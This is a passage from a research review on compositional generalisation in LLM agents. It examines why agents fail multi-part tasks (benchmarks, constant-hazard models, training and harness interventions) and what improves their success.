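Prompted agents' success fell much further than multiplying their success rates on the individual parts would predict. They completed 24.9% of the combined tasks, far below the prediction for eight parts, even though most of the tasks have only two. The finetuned agents' average is closer to the prediction, but the best of them, HTML-T5++, fell from 95.2% to 61.5%. At 95.2% per part, it should have completed 67% of the tasks even if all of them had eight parts. When prompted agents failed, they often left out a necessary step.

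The test with reversed instructions kept the same parts in the same order and changed only the wording, from "do A and then do B" to "do B, after doing A". The finetuned agents' success rate fell by almost 24 percentage points. Furuta and colleagues suggest that these agents don't generalise well to instructions unlike those in their training data. An agent can therefore fail a combined task because it misreads the instruction, even if it could carry out the steps in the right order.

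Across the 50 tasks, the multiplication forecast correlated at 0.69 with the agents' average success rate. Success tended to be lower with longer instructions (−0.58) and on pages with more deeply nested elements (−0.43). These correlations don't separate the causes, because adding a part usually both lowers the forecast and lengthens the instruction.

### From three parts to eight

CompWoB has too few large combinations to show how success falls with each added part. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) fills this gap with CompWoB+. A program combines parts of ten kinds, such as a login form, a table to read or a time to enter, on a single page. CompWoB+ has ten combinations at each size from three to eight parts, and each combination has ten random versions, for a total of 100 tasks per size.

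The model receives the whole page and outputs all its actions at once. It can't use the result of an action to correct a mistake, so clean success and first-try success are the same here.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, fell from 85% at three parts to 19% at eight. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, fell from 97% to 46%. CompWoB+ has no single-part tasks, but the three-part score gives an estimate of each part's reliability. If every part succeeds independently with probability $q$ at every size, then the success rate at three parts is $S_3 = q^3$, and

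$$S_8 = q^8 = S_3^{8/3}.$$

| Model | Three parts | Eight parts, forecast | Eight parts, observed | Implied reliability per part at three | Implied reliability per part at eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 99.0% | 90.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Even if the three-part scores were at the lower end of their 95% confidence intervals, the forecasts would still be 49% and 79%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because each size has only ten different combinations.

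Clustered failures can't explain the excess either, because they would make success fall more slowly than forecast. One difficult module would make it fall faster, but not by enough. Suppose one module caused all of Qwen3-8B's failures on three-part tasks. If the combinations draw evenly on the ten modules without repeating any, that module appears in 30% of three-part tasks, so it must fail half the time to produce a 15% failure rate. It would appear in 80% of eight-part tasks and cause 40% of them to fail, leaving a success rate of 60%, three times the observed rate.

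Individual parts probably became less reliable as the tasks grew. Li and colleagues interpret this mainly as a failure of compositional generalisation, since the parts were familiar. But an eight-part task also has a more crowded page, a longer instruction and a longer answer. For example, the page may contain several "Submit" buttons, which gives the model more chances to click the wrong one than it would have on a smaller page.

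A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations by using a page with eight modules and an instruction that concerns only three. A low score would suggest that crowding is the problem. If the score stayed near 85% for Qwen3-8B, the cause would more likely be the longer instruction or the need to coordinate eight actions. Li and colleagues don't report this test, though their method of working through the modules separately before answering raised the eight-part scores to 61% and 88%, close to the forecasts.

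They also didn't run a frontier model on CompWoB+. A larger open model, Qwen3-14B, did better overall, but its success rate still fell by about a quarter when the number of parts rose from seven to eight. The strongest models are far ahead of all of these on other web tasks. Li and colleagues quote a 67.3% success rate for GPT-5.5 on a version of WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Qwen3-8B completed 12.1% of a subset of a similar version. The decline on CompWoB+ may therefore be much smaller for agents in late 2026.

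### Two steps, separately and together

The reliability of single parts has to be inferred from CompWoB+'s results, but *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly, using written questions that each need one commonsense choice and one piece of arithmetic. In one example, someone has a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and must store the electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. The model has to work out how many items go into the cabinet. It also answers each step as a separate question. One asks which items belong in the cabinet, and the other names them and asks only for the total.

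This design lets researchers count how often a model gets both steps of the same question right when asked separately, without assuming that errors are independent. Across 61 open models, the median model did so for nearly 75% of questions but answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest combined score, fell from 90.0% to 73.3%. Models trained specifically for reasoning had gaps as large as those of ordinary chat models.

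People showed no such gap. Alazraki and colleagues gave the questions to 45 crowd workers with no special expertise and made sure nobody saw both a combined question and its separate steps. The workers got both steps right for 78.9% of questions and the combined question right for 82.8%.

AgentCoMa also checks the effect of question length, which CompWoB+ does not. The arithmetic questions were already about as long as the combined ones, so Alazraki and colleagues lengthened only the commonsense questions, by adding the numbers needed for the arithmetic. Across 16 models, average accuracy on the commonsense step fell from 88% to 81%. The same models' average gap between separate and combined success was 29 percentage points, so extra text and distracting numbers probably explain only a small part of that gap.

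The large losses appeared when the models had to combine two different kinds of reasoning, while combining two steps of the same kind caused little loss. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, these 16 models lost less than one percentage point on average. On Bamboogle, where both steps require factual knowledge, they got both steps right separately for 53% of questions and answered 52% of the combined questions correctly.

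The separate questions may also contain hints that the combined question lacks. "Which items go into the cabinet?" makes clear that the model has a choice to make. The combined question only requires a number, so models may sometimes fail because they don't notice the choice. But prompting models to pose and answer their own follow-up questions reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points, so a general hint to break the problem up was not enough.

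The pattern is less clear for closed models. The July 2026 version of Alazraki and colleagues' paper includes preliminary scores for several of them. OpenAI's o3-mini got 88% on each step and 72% on the combination, a little below the 77% predicted by multiplying the step scores. GPT-4o got 72% and 76% on the steps and 68% on the combination, well above the predicted 55%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short more clearly, getting 92% and 94% on the steps but 71% on the combination. The OpenAI scores come from only 60 questions, and all these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

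Despite its name, AgentCoMa does not test agents acting in an environment. It is good evidence that two familiar steps can be harder when combined, but the size of the gap may be different for agents that can see and correct their mistakes.

### Six levels of difficulty on a desktop computer

The tasks in *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different team than LEAF, do require agents to act. The agents use a mouse and keyboard to work in ordinary programs on a simulated desktop. To create a task, one language model proposes a simple job and an agent carries it out. The model then proposes another job that follows from the last, and so on. A summary of the first $n$ jobs becomes a single instruction at difficulty level $n$.

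In one example, the level 1 task is to search for a college's academic calendar. By level 6, the agent must find the graduation date, create a calendar event with a note about bringing a gown, and set a reminder for the day before.

OpenAI's o4-mini, with no added planning software, completed 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at level 6. GPT-5.1 did much better in Agent S3, a harness that adds planning and self-checking. The table compares GPT-5.1's scores, each from 50 tasks, with powers of its level 1 success rate.

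| Level | Success, GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 | Forecast, $0.62^n$ | Average steps | Average programs used | Memory span in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 32% | 38% | 12 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 23 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 22% | 15% | 34 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 5 | 16% | 9% | 41 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 6 | 14% | 6% | 45 | 3.3 | 18 |

The decline starts close to the forecast and then becomes gentler, the opposite of the pattern in CompWoB+. The gentler decline also appeared in versions of the benchmark that Xie and colleagues created with three other models. Unequal difficulty probably contributes. If some chains contain only jobs the agent usually completes and others include one it almost never completes, the easier chains keep the average up at higher levels.

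A level 6 task also may not require all six parts. In the college example, one of the original jobs was to scroll back through the calendar month by month. The final instruction doesn't mention scrolling, so an agent can skip that part by going straight to the right date.

Scoring errors could raise the results at the higher levels too. Another language model judges success from screenshots, and in a stress test it accepted 12% of runs that Xie and colleagues had altered to fail narrowly. If it accepted that share of all failures, a true success rate of 6% would be measured as about 17%. Most failures are probably easier to recognise than the altered runs, so the error should be smaller.

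Difficulty level is a poor measure of composition because other demands rise with it, as the last three columns of the table show. From level 1 to level 6, the number of steps and the memory span (the longest gap, in steps, between reading a piece of information and using it) both grow ninefold, and the agent has to move between more programs. An agent that fails at level 6 might have forgotten a date or clicked the wrong part of the screen. Xie and colleagues found that inaccurate clicks were a common cause of failure, and each extra step gives an agent another chance to make one.

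### Success over longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how success falls with the length of a task, regardless of how many parts it has. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs, and an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on software tasks. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the comparison with $q^n$ depends on the shape of the decline.

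The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of that shape in 2025. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that for every minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that ends the attempt. If the hazard is $\lambda$ per minute and $T$ is the 50% time horizon, success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T}.$$

This is the $q^n$ rule in continuous form. If a task has $n$ parts of $d$ minutes each, then $t = nd$ and $q = e^{-\lambda d}$. The horizon acts as a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

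The model also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 32% as long as its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes if that horizon is an hour. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. METR fits a different curve. With a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, it gives a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On METR's curve, success therefore starts to fall sooner than a constant hazard implies, but falls more slowly on long tasks.

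Unequal difficulty can produce exactly that shape. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but the hazard varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $1/T$. Averaging over the tasks gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,T e^{-T\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/T}.$$

Success is then 80% at a quarter of the 50% horizon and 20% at four times that horizon, matching the figures above. A gentle average decline is therefore compatible with a steep decline on every individual task. The match doesn't prove that the hazard is constant within each task, since other assumptions could produce a similar curve.

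The CompWoB+ results are unusual because the half-life shrinks as the tasks grow. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini's three-part score implies a half-life of 68 parts, but its eight-part score implies a half-life of only seven. For Qwen3-8B, the half-life falls from 13 parts to about three. A constant hazard would give the same half-life at every size, so the hazard per part must rise as the tasks grow.

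Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Xie and colleagues asked a model to write long tasks directly instead of chaining smaller ones, and kept only those that their agent could complete while they were creating the benchmark. GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 completed 48% of the kept tasks meant to take 20 to 30 actions, but 20% of the tasks at level 3 of AgentSynth, which average 23 steps. The selection probably explains much of the difference, since only 11% of the directly written tasks of that length were kept. The average success rate on long tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers keep.

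### Hard tasks with few parts

Difficulty can rise sharply even when the number of parts stays small. In *BuilderBench*, by Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025), agents must build structures from blocks with a simulated robot arm. The easy tasks are straightforward sequences of picking up and placing blocks. Ghugare and colleagues write that stacking ten blocks shouldn't be much harder than stacking two with a planner that controls the arm.

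The agents used GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer than the models in most of the other experiments. Agents that kept notes between attempts averaged over 90% success on the 23 easy tasks. That figure measures eventual success within three attempts, so it doesn't show how many structures the agents built on the first try. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on two of the 27 hard tasks, and nearly all the others succeeded on none. Each agent had only one run per task, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the gap between easy and hard tasks is too large for that to explain.

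The hard tasks require more than stacking extra blocks. In one, the agent must build a T-shape from three blocks, with two side by side on top of one. If the bottom block faces the usual way, the top blocks fall off. The agent has to turn the bottom block about 45 degrees so that its diagonal, which is longer than its side, supports both top blocks. An agent that can reliably pick up, turn and place blocks may still not think of this.

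Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task in all three attempts. It repeatedly tried to place the second top block directly, although the structure was unstable, and eventually settled for holding one block in the air. It concluded in its notes that at most two of the three blocks could be placed correctly. Even a perfect score on single pick-and-place actions would not usefully predict success on this task, because $q^n$ leaves out the chance of finding the right plan.

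## Why do agents fail to combine steps they can do separately, and what helps?

A familiar step can become harder inside a combination for at least four reasons. The model may have practised too few combinations. The record of a long run may look unlike anything the model saw in training. Mistakes that stay in the record may lead to more mistakes. A crowded observation may make the relevant part hard to pick out. Researchers have tested each explanation by changing the suspected cause and measuring how much the success rate recovers. Practice on short combinations has helped in almost every experiment, though usually less as tasks grow longer. An agent may also fail because it doesn't know some fact about its environment, which is a separate problem.

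### Too few practised combinations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) represents multi-step problems as graphs of intermediate results and shows that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do worse as the graphs become more complex. One explanation is that a model learns pieces of solutions common in its training data and reuses them when a new problem looks similar. This works until the problem needs a connection the model has rarely or never seen. For example, an agent that has always found the key close to the chest might cross the river first and look for the key on the far bank.

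Some errors fit this account well. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that models trained to imitate correct answers often produced a familiar combination when they got a new one wrong.

Combinations are also much rarer than single skills in training data, according to *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026). In their experiment, a model trained on 4,000 one-skill examples scored −22.75 on WildBench, a test of complex chat requests on which GPT-4o scores 59.3. Adding 500 two-skill examples raised the score to 23.91. A language model grades the answers, though, so some of the gain may come from better-written examples rather than practice at combining skills.

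In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ran a more controlled test called Atom-Task. The model applies a list of operations to a short sequence of symbols. The five possible operations include reversing the sequence and duplicating it. After each operation, the model writes down the new sequence and the operations still to do. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on single steps, on chains of three, or on a mixture of three-step and five-step chains. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps, so the copies practised about the same number of steps in different arrangements.

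| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step and five-step chains | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three-step chains, final answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Compounding errors don't account for the weak result after single-step training. If errors only compounded, a model that solves 91.8% of three-step chains should solve 77% of nine-step chains, but this one solved 22%. After training on three-step chains, it should have solved 98% and solved 79%. Practice with short chains therefore closed most of the gap.

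The model didn't need to practise every operation within chains. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained it on single steps and chains, with one operation appearing only as a single step. It solved 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on which operation that was. If the test chains were random, about 87% of them contained that operation. The networks tested on SCAN almost always failed a similar test with "jump", but Qwen3-4B had extensive earlier training and could write out intermediate results.

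A simple inequality shows why single-step practice can be enough in principle and still fail in practice. If a chain of $T$ steps goes wrong, one of its steps must be the first to go wrong. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that step $i$ fails when all the earlier steps were right. Then

$$P(\text{the chain fails}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{T} \varepsilon_i.$$

Liang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for language models. But each $\varepsilon_i$ must apply to the situations that arise inside the chain, which may differ from those in training. When they differ, the bound gains an extra term for each step, equal to the largest difference in average loss between the two sets of situations across all models under consideration. Single-step training can leave this term large. For example, a model may be very good at reversing a sequence but have never practiced doing so with six more operations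 still to perform.

### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is trained to make its successful outputs more likely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach composition in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They first taught 25 functions that alter a string of characters to Llama-3.1-8B. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and the later problems didn't include their definitions, so the model had to remember what each one did.

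With reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems but fewer than 25% of nested pairs. Multiplying the success rates for two single functions would predict about 81% for pairs. With reinforcement learning on pairs, it solved 64% of pairs, around 30% of triples and 15% of problems with four functions. These test problems used only functions that the second stage of training had left out. Most of the remaining errors (55%) were mistakes within a single function, and errors such as ignoring the nesting had become much rarer.

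The training method mattered as well as the data. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs, and it scored only 15% on pairs and 2.6% on triples.

Other experiments agree that practice on combinations carries over better than practice on parts:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed problems that needed both.
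- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gave the same starting model equal amounts of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. On unseen chains of four, the first version scored 14.8% and the second 42.6%.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into two-part problems for training. A model with four billion parameters then solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems.

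He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied what makes some combinations harder than others, using tasks on data structures such as lists and search trees. Repeating one operation was easiest. Alternating between insertions and deletions was harder, and training on single operations barely helped models switch between them. This fits AgentCoMa, where performance dropped most when a question combined two different kinds of reasoning. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model must later combine. Models were nearly perfect on the separate operations in those tasks, yet after single-operation training, their success on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as the task grew. Practice on whole tasks helped a lot, but success still dropped sharply with length.

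Studies agree less on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has never practised it. Yuan and colleagues' model had no composed examples of the functions before reinforcement learning on pairs. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes its results as "in tension" with theirs. In that study, reinforcement learning extended chains from two parts to between three and five, but only if the earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. When the model first had supervised practice on combinations, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 50%.

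How often each model succeeded before reinforcement learning began may explain why these results differ. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 83% of the time. With a chance of one in ten thousand, it almost never does. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some pairs after practising only single functions. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on single steps made 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks and never wrote a correct program, and reinforcement learning from that starting point made no progress.

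*Irreducible Supervision* also tested a model that had already practised combinations and solved 20.4% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised that figure by 2.1 percentage points, but the advantage had disappeared by 512 attempts. The training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, so someone who measured only success within 512 attempts would see no benefit.

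That finding may not hold everywhere. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their model generalised to arrangements of calculations not seen in training.

### Practice across several services

Most of these experiments score written answers, but the AllSpark Team's *CompoWorld* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act. It contains 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. A program picks five services and links them in a random walk of seven to twelve visits. Each link requires information from the previous service, and at least one service needs a second visit because a step in between has made the first reading out of date. A coding agent then writes a realistic task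 based on the walk and checks that it can be solved.

In the most useful comparison, two copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each learned from 1,000 example runs, one from tasks within single services and the other from tasks across several. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across applications, the single-service copy completed 12.8% of tasks and the multi-service copy 33.3%. The original model completed 10.3%, so training within single services added very little. On a test of banking customer support, the single-service copy scored 9.6%, the multi-service copy 17.5%, and the original model 10.7%.

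Both copies practiced on the same number of runs, but the second may have seen many more steps, because a task that visits services at least seven times probably takes more actions than one that stays in a single service. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in Atom-Task by matching the number of steps. Composition still helped there, so composition itself plausibly helped in CompoWorld too, but the 20-point gap may overstate its effect.

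The gains came mainly from imitation, with reinforcement learning adding only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that imitation taught their model little, but the two experiments used different demonstrations. For imitation, the AllSpark Team used successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Yuan and colleagues used correct solutions from their model's own attempts.

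Even the fully trained agent often failed to complete the whole workflow. On AutomationBench, it averaged 73% with partial credit for each requirement it met, but it met every requirement in only 32% of tasks.

### A record unlike anything in training

In a standard harness, the model reads the record of the whole run before every action. Even if the next action is simple, by the fiftieth step the model has to choose it after reading a long record of observations, plans and corrections. It may never have seen a record like that in training. More practice on long runs would help, but it is expensive, and there will always be tasks longer than the ones the model practiced on.

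Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, instead change what the model sees. They describe a call to the model as "locally in-distribution" if its input is familiar enough for the model to handle reliably, even if the task as a whole is new and the exact input never appeared in training.

Their recursive harness is designed to produce such calls. Imagine a task that asks how many of 5,000 questions are about places:

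1. The harness stores the questions outside the model's input. The main model sees the instruction and can look at small samples.
2. The main model writes a short program that divides the questions into batches.
3. For each batch, the program makes a fresh call to a language model and asks it to label the questions.
4. The program stores the labels and adds them up, without the main model having to read them all.

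With 50,000 questions there would be more calls, but each would look the same as before, and the main model could write almost the same program.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, success on the long versions closely tracked success on the short ones as both rose. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones.

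Simpler harnesses also did well when ordinary code could solve the task. CodeAct, which lets the model write and run code but not make further calls to a language model, generalised well on MRCRv2 (finding particular passages in a very long text) and GraphWalks (following links in a network). A program that solves a short version of either task also works on a long one. The recursive harness had a clearer advantage on tasks that require judging the meaning of each item, such as labelling questions. On those tasks, the model using Pi, a coding-agent harness that can also start sub-agents, learned habits that worked only at short lengths, such as writing out long lists by hand.

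The recursive harness doesn't always help. On eight harder benchmarks, Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 without a harness and 15.3 with the recursive one. Training on the short tasks raised its score with the recursive harness to 22.3, about what it scored without a harness. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 without a harness and 46.1 with the recursive one, before any extra training. Apparently a model must already be good enough at dividing up tasks to benefit from a harness that lets it divide them.

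Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on artificial tasks that called for the same kinds of program as the benchmarks but had different content. This version, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5. It passed work to other calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43% before training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested composition more directly. They selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given separately, and joined them in random groups of four. The agent had to solve each task to unlock the next, with at most two attempts at each. Multiplying the individual success rates predicts that it would finish about 90% of the groups even with only one attempt per task, but it finished 55%. The prediction is somewhat too high because the tasks were chosen for the model's success on them, and some of those successes would have been lucky. But that is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap.

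By default, the agent worked through all four tasks in one growing record and finished 55% of the groups. After extra training, it learned to solve one task and then hand the rest to a new copy of the harness with an empty record, and it finished 77.5%. Telling it to hand over the remaining tasks without that training lowered the figure from 55% to 47%. The extra training also did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 19% to 10%. Fresh records helped only an agent that could already solve the individual tasks and had practised handing them over.

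A short written summary can provide some of the same benefit without a special harness. In Atom-Task, the model normally wrote out the remaining operations and the current sequence at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed some of this information from the format, average success on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. On three-step chains, where there is much less to keep track of, it fell by only about one point.

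### Mistakes that stay in view

A record can cause trouble through its mistakes as well as its length. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes may contain another mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning.

Their test removes the need to plan. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of its common words. At every turn it sees one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would complete 68 turns without a mistake in more than half of its runs.

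To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history was entirely correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Larger size largely removed this effect, and very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest, as the share of wrong answers in the history grew.

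Self-conditioning can affect an agent only after its first mistake, because until then there are no mistakes in the record. It therefore can't lower clean success or explain the steep decline on CompWoB+, where the model submits all its actions at once. An agent that has crossed the river without the key might still row back for it, but self-conditioning would make that repair less likely to succeed. It should therefore matter for first-try success in environments that allow repairs, and for retries with retained history. Sinha and colleagues report that it is also a significant cause of failure for agents in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and the simulated shopping site WebShop.

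Models that reason at length before answering seem to avoid self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue a correct result rather than to continue the text. They also point out that the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers. Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering, but asking those models to check their work didn't fully solve it.

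Most leading agents now reason before acting, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models of 2024. But adding numbers is much simpler than operating a website, where an agent often has to consult its earlier actions. It can't ignore the record of those actions if it has no other way to learn that the raft has gone.

### Too many parts in one observation

An agent can have trouble at the very first step if the page in front of it is crowded, as on CompWoB+, where the model has to match each part of the instruction to the right form, table or button. Li and colleagues tackle this by creating small practice environments while the agent is working on the task:

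1. The model chooses one part of the goal, such as logging in, and copies out only the part of the page that it needs.
2. It proposes actions for that part.
3. A program runs the actions in an isolated simulator and checks whether they work. If they fail, the model can try again, up to a limit.
4. The successful actions go into the prompt as examples, and the model then answers the full task.

With this method, success on eight-part tasks rose from 19% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues take this improvement as further evidence that the models had trouble combining the parts. But besides reducing clutter, the method gives the model extra tries and reliable feedback on them, and either could raise the score by itself.

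Li and colleagues' experiments on WebArena's realistic websites separate these effects better. The agent practised on parts of the tasks, judged its own actions and learned from those judgements by reinforcement learning, without ever seeing the correct answers. The table shows what happened when they removed one or both ways of dividing the task but kept the same training budget.

| Practice before the test | Success on WebArena |
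|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| Whole goal, whole page | 12.5% |
| Whole goal, part of the page | 12.4% |
| Part of the goal, whole page | 15.0% |
| Part of the goal, part of the page | 21.0% |

Showing the agent less of the page helped only when it also had a smaller goal, so the agent needs to know which part of the task it is working on as well as having less to look at. Smaller tasks also made its judgements more reliable, raising their agreement with human judgements from 0.71 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. After practising on WebArena, the agent improved from 18.2% to 22.7% on WorkArena, a separate set of office tasks, so it had learned more than the details of particular websites.

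Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, found that models were more likely to solve hard math problems at least once in several tries when given sub-questions. They infer that the models already had the necessary knowledge and couldn't combine it without help. But a good sub-question may also give away part of the plan. In AgentCoMa, models that had to write their own follow-up questions gained very little, so dividing the problem well may be the difficult part.

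### Is explicit symbolic structure necessary?

Shahid and Rothe hold that agents need explicit rules and a way to enforce them. Their best evidence is AGEL-Comp's large lead over the plain agent on first tries. Zhang and colleagues' work also gives this position some support. They call their harness neurosymbolic because a program, rather than the neural network, puts the pieces together. A correct program works at any length, which is hard to guarantee for a network that has to keep track of everything itself.

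Training can substantially improve a model's ability to combine steps without a separate symbolic system to check the rules. CompoWorld more than doubled a model's success on AutomationBench by changing only its training examples. In Atom-Task, Qwen3-4B solved 90% of nine-step chains after practising chains of at most five. These results don't show that training produces a general rule, because success still falls as chains get longer. The success rate of Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, fell from 64% on two functions to 15% on four.

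The two positions overlap. The model in Atom-Task also uses an explicit structure, since it writes out a list of remaining operations and removes one at each step. When Liang and colleagues trained it on the same three-step chains without written steps, it solved 5% of nine-step chains instead of 79%. The recursive harness also depends on a model that has learned to write good programs. Structure helps in both cases, and the remaining disagreement is about whether something outside the model has to enforce it. AGEL-Comp's plan checker can stop a bad plan before the agent acts on it, but a list the model writes for itself can't, and the model may miscopy or ignore that list.

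Settling this would require an experiment that varies training and enforcement separately. It could compare an agent that has practised combining steps with one that hasn't, run each with and without a plan checker, and score their first tries on new tasks. If the trained agent gained little from the checker, training would be enough for tasks of that kind.

The existing results are hard to compare because they use different definitions of success:

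| Experiment | What counts as success | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| AGEL-Comp | Completing a quest on the first try | First-try success, possibly clean success |
| Liang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, He and colleagues | A correct written answer, with no feedback from an environment | First-try success, with no chance to repair an action |
| The AllSpark Team, on AutomationBench | Meeting every requirement of a task in a run | First-try success |
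| Sinha and colleagues, 15-turn result | No mistake up to a given turn | Clean success |
| Li and colleagues, on CompWoB+ | A correct final answer after practice in a simulator | First-try success only if the practice doesn't count |
| Zhang and colleagues, groups of four tasks | Solving all four, with up to two attempts at each | Eventual success |
| *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* | At least one correct program in 64 or 512 attempts | Eventual success with memory-free retries |

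Only Shahid and Rothe report both first-try and eventual success for the same agents, so the symbolic approach has the most direct evidence about first tries. That evidence comes from one game, though, and the agent used for comparison may have had no lasting memory. The evidence for training covers many more tasks, but much of it comes from small models writing answers to artificial puzzles. CompoWorld does the most to address this weakness, because its agents had to act across several services and meet every requirement to pass.

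## Does a failed first try show that the agent could not combine what it knew?

A failed first try usually doesn't show that the agent could not combine what it knew. The agent may have combined known steps badly, which is a failure of composition, but it may instead have lacked a fact that only acting would reveal, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. The best evidence for telling these reasons for failure apart comes from LEAF, a set of robot tasks with hidden causes that Xie and colleagues published in November 2026. The two best agents failed about half of their first tries. A new agent usually succeeded when it was given the record of such a failure and an explanation of the hidden cause.

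Anyone who infers from a failed first try that an agent can't combine what it knows relies on four premises:

1. The agent could already perform each step reliably in the conditions the task created.
2. It had the facts it needed to choose a plan that works.
3. It carried out its plan without slipping.
4. The failure was typical of the agent, and didn't come from one bad run or from the format of the test.

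In the river example, an agent that reaches the chest without the key scores zero, whatever the reason. If the key lay in plain view on the near bank, the agent put its steps in the wrong order, which is a failure of composition. If the key was under a stone and nothing hinted at this, the agent lacked information. If the agent picked up the key and dropped it in the river, it made an error in carrying out a step.

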